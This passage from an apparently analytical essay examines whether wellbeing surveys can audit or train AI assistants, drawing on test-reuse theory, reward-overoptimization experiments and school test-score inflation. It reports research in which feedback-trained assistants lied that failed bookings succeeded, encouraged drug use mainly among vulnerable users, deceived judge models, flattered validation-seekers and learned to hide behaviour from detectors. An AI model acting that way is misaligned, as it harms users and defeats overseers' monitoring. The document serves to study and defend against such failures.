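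Fifty rounds of feedback at most double the margin, because the margin depends on the logarithm of N. Both margins are still much wider than the half-point differences between versions assumed earlier. The formula allows for the most extreme spread of scores, with half the panel at 0 and half at 100. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margins shrink to roughly one and two points. Narrowing the wider margin to half a point would take about 70,000 panellists, and the first version alone would need about 18,000. Reuse therefore multiplies the required sample by about four, but most of the difficulty comes from how small the effects are.

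The calculation also assumes that using the other 29 versions doesn't change how panellists answer about the thirtieth, which is doubtful.

The panel becomes unreliable sooner when teams share it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when one competitor holds several accounts under the Ladder, the sample needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five product teams that each query the panel and share their results are in much the same position as a competitor with five accounts.

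A held-out measure also becomes unreliable sooner when it gives detailed results. A company may want to know which version is best for teenagers, for people who live alone, or on the statement about sleep, and each of these rankings has its own top score to beat. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that the sample needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria when a benchmark's users can weight them however they like. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. A program made thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then used the leaderboard's feedback to combine the rules. On average, the result wrongly came first in 49% of trials with feedback on a single overall score, and in 95% with feedback on every criterion, limited to entries that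 no earlier entry had beaten on all of them. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. A company can reduce the risk by choosing a few important comparisons in advance.

### What happened when people reused test data

In practice, reuse has usually done much less harm than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 entries each. Kaggle splits its test data into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition, while their private scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. If competitors had overfitted to the public part, their public scores would have been higher than their private ones.

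In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, overfitting typically accounted for a gap of less than one percentage point between public and private scores, even among the best entries, and one competition had over 35,000 entries. Five of the 34 had larger average gaps, and all five had unusual data. In one, the public and private parts were not comparable random samples. Another had a public test set of just 90 examples. A third had about 4,000 recordings, but they came from only seven people. Surveying a small panel many times carries the same risk, since thousands of answers from a few people can be worth little more than a few answers. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

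In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues examined the same worry using ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used to compare models for almost a decade. They collected new images for each, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran old and new models on them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images than on the originals, and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

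If overfitting had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had been through more rounds of tuning on the old images. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the old ImageNet scores almost exactly.

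Blum and Hardt had already suggested that such results occur partly because an analyst who reacts only to clear improvements on the previous best is in effect following the Ladder without knowing it.

More recent experiments have found similar results. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and compared choosing their settings on a validation set with choosing them on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated scores. But in 20 of the 24 combinations of model type and benchmark in their main results, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the rankings barely changed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such harm in about 60% of the searches for settings it analysed.

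AI agents now do some of this work, and Bertran and colleagues tested whether the agents' gains on reused validation data carry over to unseen data. Their agents developed models for eight tasks, some of them over several hundred attempts, and validation scores stayed close to scores on unseen data. One-bit feedback worked as well as full scores. The results changed when the researchers gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of the 102 points where the validation score improved, it was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. Access to individual answers therefore matters a great deal, and a company that seals its audit should withhold those answers, as well as the averages, from the people and agents building the model.

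### Leaderboards with commercial stakes

The Kaggle and ImageNet studies describe people tuning classifiers in the 2010s, when much less money depended on the results. For language models, a closer comparison is Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organizers had let a few companies test many versions of their models in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

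To show how much luck could contribute to a rating, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. At that margin, a company that submitted 27 identical copies and published the best rating could expect to gain about 20 points from luck alone. Picking the best of ten versions by a noisy survey inflates the winner's score in the same way, except that here the public sees only the winner. Singh and colleagues want the organizers to publish every score and cap the number of private versions. A wellbeing audit could adopt the same rule by recording every look at the measure, including looks at versions that the company dropped.

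New votes would show whether a high rating was due to luck, but not whether it came from training on Chatbot Arena data. Singh and colleagues also trained versions of a model with different shares of that data in the training mix. Raising the share from none to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from similar questions, while performance on other tasks improved little. The model had become better at what Chatbot Arena's visitors ask and like, so new votes from the same kind of visitor would confirm the gain.

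Contaminated benchmarks are a cruder case. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small, older models that scored well on leaderboards after training on the public test questions, though they had no real general ability. The WHO-5's questions are also public, and any large language model has very probably been trained on them, so only the respondents' answers are secret.

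### New respondents don't cure a change in meaning

A held-out survey can lose value because the company overfits to the survey's respondents or because the score no longer measures what it used to. These two problems need different remedies.

In the earlier formula for a version's score, M = W + E + H, overfitting to respondents means the company has chosen versions whose random error, E, happened to be high in one sample. E is different in a new sample of respondents, so the false gain disappears. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each one to a validation set after use. This is easier with surveys than with most test data, because a company with millions of users can draw a new sample for every audit and let its teams explore the old ones.

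Surveying new respondents doesn't remove H, the part of the score that can rise without helping anyone, because they have used the same assistant. Suppose a new version's constant reassurance adds two points to its users' scores without helping them. A survey of 1,600 new respondents will show a rise of about two points, and a survey of 160,000 will show the same rise with a smaller margin of error, making the company more confident in the false conclusion that users are better off. Comparing them with the old version's users won't remove H either, because only the new version's users have heard the reassurance.

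A person's answer to "I have felt calm and relaxed" can depend on what the assistant has been telling them, whereas an image classifier can't change what a photograph shows. Recht and colleagues divide a drop in classifier accuracy into parts due to test reuse, a change in the kind of images, and sampling error. All three concern which images are in the test, so they don't cover a case in which the model changes the correct answers.

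The reusable holdout and the Ladder guarantee only that a score in the sample is close to the score in the whole population, so they don't help if the assistant has persuaded the whole population to answer more cheerfully. The sample score will then match the population score, but both will be misleading. One-bit feedback can still favour the more flattering versions of the assistant, as full scores can, and every step will be a real rise in the average score.

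To detect a change in what the scores mean, a company needs evidence from outside the questionnaire. Trained interviewers could assess a few hundred users of the old and new versions without knowing which version each person used. If users of the new version score higher on the WHO-5 than users of the old version whom the interviewers judge to be equally well, the new version has probably changed how people answer. The interviews would be expensive, and the assistant might also influence what people tell an interviewer, though probably less than it influences their answers on a quick form.

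### Counting decisions instead of months

The risk of overfitting to a survey's respondents depends on how many decisions have drawn on the same respondents, how much the company learned each time, and how many respondents there were. The number of decisions is therefore a much better guide than the survey's age to how much longer it can be used before overfitting makes it unreliable.

If the audit group reports only pass or fail on the panel of 5,000 twice a year, the company will have made ten decisions after five years. There are at most 1,023 versions it could have tested along the way, and the formula's margin is about 1.7 times as wide as for a single look. If a dashboard instead shows the panel's weekly averages for each of the five statements in ten groups of users, to one decimal place, it reports 2,600 numbers in the first year. By the end of that year, the formula's margin is over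 100 points on a 100-point scale, so it guarantees nothing. The real damage would probably be far smaller, judging by the Kaggle results, but the company would have no proof of that. If it drew new respondents for each decision, the count would start again each time, and only the ordinary risk of false alarms would build up.

Neither the time elapsed nor the number of decisions a survey has informed predicts when its score will change in meaning. A single release that makes the assistant much more reassuring could change what the score means, even if nobody on the model team has ever seen the survey, while ten releases that only fix arithmetic errors might not. It therefore makes sense to check the survey against interviews or other outside evidence after any large change in how the assistant talks to people, however few decisions the survey has informed.

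## Experiments: models trained on user feedback and checked against a second measure

A company can't directly tell how far a wellbeing survey has drifted from its users' real wellbeing, because it has no better measure to compare the survey with. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by treating one measure as the truth, training a model on a different measure, and recording both.

### A gold model in place of people

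*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, set the pattern for these experiments in 2022. They used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights) as the ground truth, in place of human judgments. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used 90,000 of those comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model to score well on each proxy and measured how its gold score changed.

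They did this both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n replies. To measure how far either method had moved the model from its starting point, they used KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same replies. It is 0 before any optimization, 1.4 for the best of ten replies and 5.9 for the best of a thousand. If d is its square root, the gain in gold score, R, followed these curves:

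best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the size of the early gain and β the strength of the later loss. Both can depend on the proxy's size and training data.

Each curve rises and then falls. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes where ln d = α ÷ β − 1. With best-of-n, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, choosing among ten replies would raise the gold score by 0.90 standard deviations. The gain would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 replies, then shrink as more were added. The researchers worked out the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

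The proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall, so anyone watching only the training measure would have seen steady progress. Lambert describes this as the recurring pattern in such training runs. Regressional failure alone can't explain the fall, because well-behaved random error shrinks the gains from optimizing but never turns them into a loss.

At first, reinforcement learning raised the gold score less than best-of-n did for the same rise in proxy score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score. This fits the earlier point that selection is safer mainly because companies do less of it.

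### What later experiments changed

The same rise and fall occurs in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

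How far a company can safely optimize depends on how much feedback it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They also proved a ceiling on the gain in an idealized model:

largest gain = σ √( 2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM) )

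M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the company allows, σ is the spread of gold scores, and p is the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the second term, more optimization brings no further gain and may do harm. Ten times as much data raises that term by only about 2.3.

The measured peaks followed the same pattern, growing with the square root of the logarithm of M. If the gain were strictly proportional to that, 500 times as much data would raise it by about 40%. This matters for wellbeing because a company gets far fewer survey answers than clicks, so a model that predicts survey answers would reach its limit sooner. Aouad and colleagues chose and reweighted replies from a fixed model rather than training one, so the law may not hold exactly for reinforcement learning.

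In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model with about 120 billion parameters as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges on its marks, which ran from 0 to 9, and then used each smaller judge to train three small assistants. When the training judge gave its mark straight away, most assistants eventually earned full marks from it while their marks from the gold judge fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

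When the training judge had also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, both judges' marks rose together. The researchers read the replies and found that the assistants had learned to deceive the training judge, and that the same deception worked on the gold judge. One assistant also beat a standard competitor about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark that uses a third judge. When the training judges had learned only from the gold judge's marks, without its reasoning, the gold marks fell as usual, so the gold judge did work as a check in that case.

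A judge's agreement with the gold judge on existing replies did little to predict this. Two versions of one judge, trained with and without the gold judge's reasoning, scored 0.86 and 0.85 for agreement with it. A company that used one language model to predict wellbeing for training and a similar one for its audit could therefore see both measures improve while its users' wellbeing did not. Reading a sample of conversations takes little effort and helps protect against the cruder cases.

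The early gain isn't guaranteed either. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained very small models on school mathematics problems, with a reward from a judge that had no access to the correct answers. With one judge, the acceptance rate for a model's answers to unseen problems rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With another, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. None of the twelve pairings of model and judge gained more than four percentage points in accuracy at any stage. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model gained about five points. Training on the real goal can therefore work, but a company has no equivalent of an answer key for how well its users' lives are going.

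### Simulated users who reward bad advice

These experiments replaced people with a scoring model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, came closer to the situation of a company with a thumbs-up button. They simulated conversations in four settings:

- **Therapy-talk.** A user discusses a problem, such as a temptation to abuse drugs, and gives better ratings if the assistant supports the harmful wish.
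- **Booking.** The assistant tries to book something for the user and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure.
- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and is happier with the assistant afterwards if they go ahead.
- **Politics.** A user asks about a political subject in a way that reveals their opinion, and likes agreement.

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had almost always behaved well in these settings before the experiment, with some exceptions in the advice setting. Language models also played the users and supplied the ratings. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only single replies marked good or bad, which is the kind of feedback companies get from rating buttons. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version, marked those with especially high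 or low ratings, and trained the model on them. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The assistant encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same tendency.

Realistically, only some people in a therapy-like conversation would reward bad advice, so the researchers divided those users into two groups. Most users gave good ratings to sound advice. The rest, whom the researchers call "gameable", gave good ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful wishes. The background to each conversation described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harm in that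 group and to behave properly with the other 98%.

The assistant learned to do this without being told to. Encouraging a harmful wish earned a thumbs-up only in conversations with certain kinds of background, so training made encouragement more likely in those conversations and less likely elsewhere. The assistant could please both groups of users because it could tell them apart. The result also held when the backgrounds no longer described the gameable users as gullible.

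### What the standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues then ran their trained assistants through public tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language. Many scored about the same as before training, even when every user had been gameable. The difference from the original model disappeared in the therapy setting with 2% gameable users. The test questions didn't resemble the conversations in which the assistants had learned to misbehave.

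Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data made the tests even less informative. The examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. The safety examples and the tests resembled each other more than either resembled a conversation with a dependent user asking for permission to relapse.

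A wellbeing survey avoids one of these problems because it goes to the people who had the conversations, but its average can hide the same kind of harm. Suppose an update lowers the WHO-5 scores of 2% of users by 10 points and leaves everyone else unaffected, so the average falls by 0.2 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a company would need about 157,000 respondents on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level. If it had identified the vulnerable users beforehand, perhaps from a survey taken before the update, it would need only 63 of them on each version, about as many as a random sample of 3,150 people would contain. An audit therefore needs results for a few vulnerable groups, chosen in advance, as well as an overall average.

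Language models that read the conversations detected harm better than the standard tests in some settings. They could recognize it in the therapy and political conversations, where it was open, but often missed it in the booking and advice conversations. The assistant's own reasoning didn't help detect harm. When the researchers had an assistant trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user's wellbeing. Williams and colleagues also had a language model filter harmful conversations out of the training data, and their results suggest that training against a detector can teach a model to hide a behaviour instead of dropping it.

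The researchers simulated all the users in these experiments and wrote them to reward bad behaviour. They call the advice setting unrealistic, but argue that the results would hold if only a small minority of real users gave such ratings. That seems plausible, though the experiments can't show how large that minority is, or how well an assistant would recognize its members from what real people say about themselves.

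### Heart reactions from real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a language model on the reactions of real people. Meta's chatbot lets users put a heart on a reply, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a second model on a million past examples to predict hearts, and used its predictions as a reward in training a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Two other rewards, for helpfulness and safety, kept the same weights throughout. The researchers then gave randomly chosen users one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

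| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score fell too, by a similar amount in both heart-trained versions. The assistant also learned to say goodbye, as the "bye" column shows, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation that went well. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to get one. At the highest weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply to users who had shown no sign of leaving. This is the causal failure described earlier, in which training produces the sign of a good conversation without making the conversation good. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

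Predicted hearts had looked like an excellent measure before any version of the assistant was trained to earn hearts. Across ten of those earlier versions, the average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using the prediction as one of several checks before release. After that training, the prediction still got the direction of change right, since users did leave more hearts. But the connection between a heart and a useful reply had weakened, and comparing predicted with actual hearts would not have revealed that.

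All three versions were also trained on the helpfulness and safety scores, so those scores were not held-out measures. They still fell once hearts competed with them, roughly as one would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of rewarded and unrewarded tasks. People discovered the excess of goodbyes by reading the replies.

The researchers had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, which is evidence about usage rather than wellbeing. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where heavier use may well not mean greater wellbeing, but the experiment didn't measure how the users were doing.

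### Ratings before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared what people said at the end of a conversation with what they said once they knew how things had turned out. The experiment trained two shopping assistants, using a large language model to stand in for the customers and rate the conversations. For one assistant, the model rated each conversation as soon as the customer had decided what to buy. For the other, the model was first told whether the product met the customer's needs.

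Two hundred people then tried the assistants. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the assistant to find out which products met it. They rated the assistant on a five-point scale after deciding whether to buy, and again after learning what they had bought. The first ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other, but the second ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. Among buyers, 64% regretted their purchase with the first assistant and 23% with the second.

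The study also scored each decision for its actual value to the customer. A product that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable product scored up to 1 depending on its price. The assistant trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, and the one trained on later ratings averaged 0.43. The difference was again much smaller on standard tests. On a sycophancy test, where lower is better, a model trained on immediate ratings scored 70% and one trained on later ratings scored 67%.

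This is good evidence for asking people later, because the later answers exposed a harm that the immediate ratings missed completely. It is equally good evidence for training on the later measure, because the assistant that did so was better. But the later rating depended on whether a television had 8K resolution, which the assistant couldn't change, and answers to a wellbeing survey don't depend on a fact of that kind.

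### Training on mood

Mood is closer to wellbeing than hearts or shopping ratings are, and researchers have tried using it as a reward. *RLVER* (2025) trains an assistant to raise the emotion score given by a language model playing the user. The paper reports that this brought a model with 7 billion parameters close to the leading models in empathetic conversation, with little loss of general ability.

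Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, noticed that about a quarter of the simulated users in that earlier work privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They repeated the training on a model of the same size and varied only the share of such users, from none to half. The assistant couldn't see which users they were. As a second measure, they used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They counted how often the assistant told posters they were not at fault when readers had voted that they were.

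Before training, the assistant cleared 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training without any validation-seekers left that figure unchanged. Every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in the training population added three or four points, so when half the users sought validation, the assistant cleared about half of the posters at fault. Asking for honesty barely helped, as the figure rose by 11 points for posters who asked the assistant to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 points for posters who made no request.

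The assistant had lowered its standard for everyone, becoming more supportive of posters who were in the right as well as those at fault, and it still told the two groups apart at least as clearly as before. When the researchers let the assistant see each user's goal during training, the pattern resembled the one Williams and colleagues found. The assistant supported validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users.

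So the harm spread across all users when the assistant couldn't identify the people who wanted flattery, and fell mainly on those people when it could. A real assistant that stores months of conversations probably has a lot of information about what each user likes to hear. That would make concentrated harm more likely, and an average across users hides that kind of harm.

The researchers tried replacing the emotion score with a more neutral reward, a language model's rating of the whole conversation under instructions that didn't mention agreement. The gap between models trained with half validation-seeking users and models trained with none shrank only from 17 points to 13. The conversations included users' reactions, so the ratings probably still reflected their preference for validation. WHO-5 scores predicted from conversations could have the same problem.

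Here too, scores on the usual tests barely changed. The main model's score on a sycophancy benchmark moved by about four points at most, while its tendency to excuse people at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. Scores on an empathy benchmark showed no pattern. Scores on a test of emotional validation didn't rise either, because the test counts a warm reply as validating even if the reply also tells the user what they did wrong. The measure that detected the change used an outside verdict on each case and scored replies to people at fault separately.

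### How much of the flattery comes from the reward

User feedback may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at every published checkpoint of models with fully open training, and traced most of it to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which come before any training on preferences. In a related experiment, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that tuning models to sound warmer raised their error rate by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11 points on questions in which users stated a belief.

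*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training makes sycophancy worse when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-reward replies. The two positions are compatible because a model can get most of its sycophancy early and still get more from the reward. In the mood experiment, the untrained model already excused a third of the people at fault, and the reward increased that share only when some users wanted validation. A company that kept every user signal out of training could therefore still release a flattering assistant, and would need an audit to detect the flattery.

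### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomized whether a wellbeing survey enters an assistant's training. Han and colleagues' experiment has the right design, since it randomly assigned real users to versions that differed only in the weight on one user signal, but that signal was hearts rather than a wellbeing survey. The studies that measured harm used simulated users, or people acting out a purchase, and mostly trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. It is hard to say whether larger models would show more harm or less. In the 2022 gold-model experiments, a language model five times as large as another reached its peak gold-model score after about the same amount of optimization and exploited the proxy to about the same extent, but both were far less capable than current models of working out what a user wants to hear.

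Researchers could train two otherwise identical assistants, only one of them with predicted WHO-5 scores in its reward, then randomly assign users to each and survey them a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference, the trial would need about 25,000 respondents per assistant, which any company that runs tests on the scale of Meta's could manage. The survey wouldn't be enough by itself, because one of the assistants would have been trained on predictions of its scores, so the trial would also need blind interviews of the kind described earlier. With 250 interviews per group, the interviewers could reliably detect only a difference equivalent to about five points on the survey. If survey scores rose by that much but the interviewers saw no improvement, most of the rise would probably be score inflation, a gain in the measure without a matching gain in wellbeing.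 If the interviewers also saw the improvement, the case for training on wellbeing would be much stronger.

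## Evidence from schools, marketplaces and public services that kept a second measure

American schools offer something close to the missing trial. Since the 1990s, many states have rewarded or penalized schools according to pupils' scores on a state test. Samples of pupils in the same states also take a federal test that has no direct consequences for them or their schools. If scores rise on both tests, pupils have probably learned more, but if they rise mainly on the state test, some of the rise is probably score inflation.

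The federal test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress, or NAEP. A national panel of experts decides what it covers, and trained staff, rather than the pupils' own teachers, give the test. Each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, and the government publishes no scores for individual pupils or schools, so a teacher would gain almost nothing by coaching a class for it.

### Kentucky and Texas

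Kentucky introduced a new state test in the early 1990s and promised teachers money if their schools' scores improved. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*. Fourth graders' reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, enough to put the average pupil ahead of 77% of the earlier group. Their NAEP reading scores didn't rise. In mathematics, gains on the state test between 1992 and 1996 were about four times those on NAEP.

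The gap in reading had therefore opened within two years. Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) gave test preparation and familiarity with the test much more credit for their schools' early gains than improved knowledge or skills.

In December 1997, Kentucky was still reporting test score gains in every subject (White, 1997, *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*). A month later, Education Week (1998) reported that researchers had told lawmakers they were uncomfortable with basing rewards and sanctions on the test as it stood. Following their advice would have delayed teachers' bonuses by at least two years.

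Kentucky's NAEP reading scores did rise between 1994 and 1998, but the rise was in some doubt because the 1998 test had left out some pupils with disabilities. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) describes a check that compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's reading test. The check found the gain was as large as first reported, so some real improvement may have followed the early inflation. A wellbeing audit would need a similar check if unhappy users were less likely to answer it.

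*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) made the same comparison for Texas. Pupils there had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and scores affected how the state judged teachers and principals and sometimes what it paid them. Gains on the state test were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". NAEP scores rose much less, and mostly in line with the rest of the country. The exception was fourth-grade mathematics, where Texas pupils improved by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP, well ahead of the national trend. The state test showed an even larger gain in that subject, so its scores probably reflected real improvement but exaggerated it.

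The table gives changes in standard deviations. The Texas ranges cover different racial and ethnic groups, and the last row comes from a study described below.

| Pupils and subject | Period | Change on state test | Change on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, fourth-grade reading | 1992–94 | About 0.75 | About 0 |
| Texas, fourth-grade reading | 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| Average state, reading and mathematics | Per two years, 2009–24 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

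The two tests in Texas also showed opposite trends in the gap between white and black pupils. On NAEP, the gap was about one standard deviation in 1998 and had widened slightly in four years. On the state test, it was about half that size and had shrunk considerably. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have done more of the narrow test preparation, though they didn't establish this. Some able pupils may also have reached the maximum score on an easy test, which would shrink the gap artificially. Similarly, an assistant that reassured lonely users more than other users could make them appear to be catching up in wellbeing.

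Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Pupils who did well on the state's mathematics test tended to do well on another mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. But the schools' average scores on those two tests were almost uncorrelated (0.02), while their averages on the three extra tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88. The schools weren't representative of Texas, so the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions.

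If the pattern is real, it matters for wellbeing audits, because a company comparing versions of an assistant is like a state comparing schools. A survey could be good at identifying which users are doing badly but useless for identifying which version helps them more. Most evidence that a questionnaire is valid concerns differences between people, and researchers usually collect it when little depends on the answers. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for test specialists, credits Koretz and Laura Hamilton with showing that such evidence isn't enough to justify using a test to hold schools accountable.

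### Smaller gaps and a noisy audit

The gaps have been much smaller in recent years. Across 628 pairs of two-year changes between 2009 and 2024, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. If WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a drift of that size would add one point every two years, twice the difference assumed earlier to be typical between versions. *Two Watches* doesn't claim that all of the gap is inflation. States may also have taught more of what their own tests cover.

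They also found that NAEP is a noisy check on changes over so short a time. It tests about 1,750 pupils for each state, grade and subject, and about half of the variation in its two-year changes is sampling error. State tests are far more precise because nearly every pupil takes them. A precise measure with a known bias can therefore help to correct a noisy one without the bias. For the period since 2015, leaving out the pandemic years, the figures in *Two Watches* imply this rule:

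estimated true NAEP change = −0.008 + 0.22 × (state-test change − 0.041)

The two constants are the average changes on NAEP and on the state tests. If a state's own test rises by 0.14 standard deviations in two years, the estimated true change on NAEP is about 0.014, a tenth of the reported gain. Estimates made this way have a typical error of 0.025, compared with 0.046 for the NAEP result alone and 0.022 for both tests together.

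A company that had tracked both the measures it trains on and a held-out survey over many releases could estimate in the same way how much of a new gain is real. It would need to start again after any substantial change to its training methods, because the measures might no longer be related as they were before.

### Effort, cheating and test security

One objection to these comparisons is that pupils have little reason to try hard on a test that doesn't count. Klein and colleagues reply that low effort would reduce NAEP scores by about the same amount each year, so it shouldn't affect the change over time. That is right unless effort falls over time, for instance because schools keep telling pupils that the state test is the one that matters. Only a collapse in effort could explain a gap as large as Kentucky's, but a slow decline could explain much of a gap of 0.05. A randomized comparison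 of two versions of an assistant avoids this problem because both groups of users have equal reason to answer carefully.

Educators in Atlanta falsified scores on the state test, and a court convicted eleven of them. But Aldeman, in *Campbell's Law, Cheating, and Atlanta's NAEP Score Gains*, points out that the city's pupils also made large gains on NAEP, which is much harder to manipulate. Among the places compared, Atlanta tied for the largest gain in eighth-grade reading and had the largest in mathematics. Aldeman concludes that Campbell's law isn't a reason to stop using data. The gains don't show that pressure on schools caused the improvement, and changes in the city's population could have contributed. But without a second test, people who learned of the cheating would have had no way to tell whether Atlanta's pupils had learned anything.

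Richard Phelps blames inflated test scores on poor security rather than on rewards and penalties. In 1987 John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, reported that elementary pupils in every state were scoring above the "national average" on commercial tests. Phelps, in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, notes that only one of the tests in Cannell's reports carried official consequences. School and district administrators ran the tests themselves, and could read the questions in advance, give pupils extra time, reuse the same questions for years and do the marking.

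Phelps is probably right that security matters a lot. Texas teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, while outsiders gave NAEP, so the Texas comparison can't separate the effect of rewards from the effect of who gave the test. But the administrators in Cannell's reports did benefit from good results, which they could announce as evidence of their own success. A product team that ran its own wellbeing survey would have a similar motive even if no bonus depended on it. Taking the survey out of the reward isn't enough if the people whose work it measures still choose the sample and write the report.

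### Audit questions inside the test

A separate audit test is often unavailable, and pupils may try less hard on it. Koretz and Beguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, proposed putting the audit inside the test that counts. Most questions would be of the usual kind, and the rest would test the same knowledge in ways that coaching for the usual questions wouldn't prepare pupils for.

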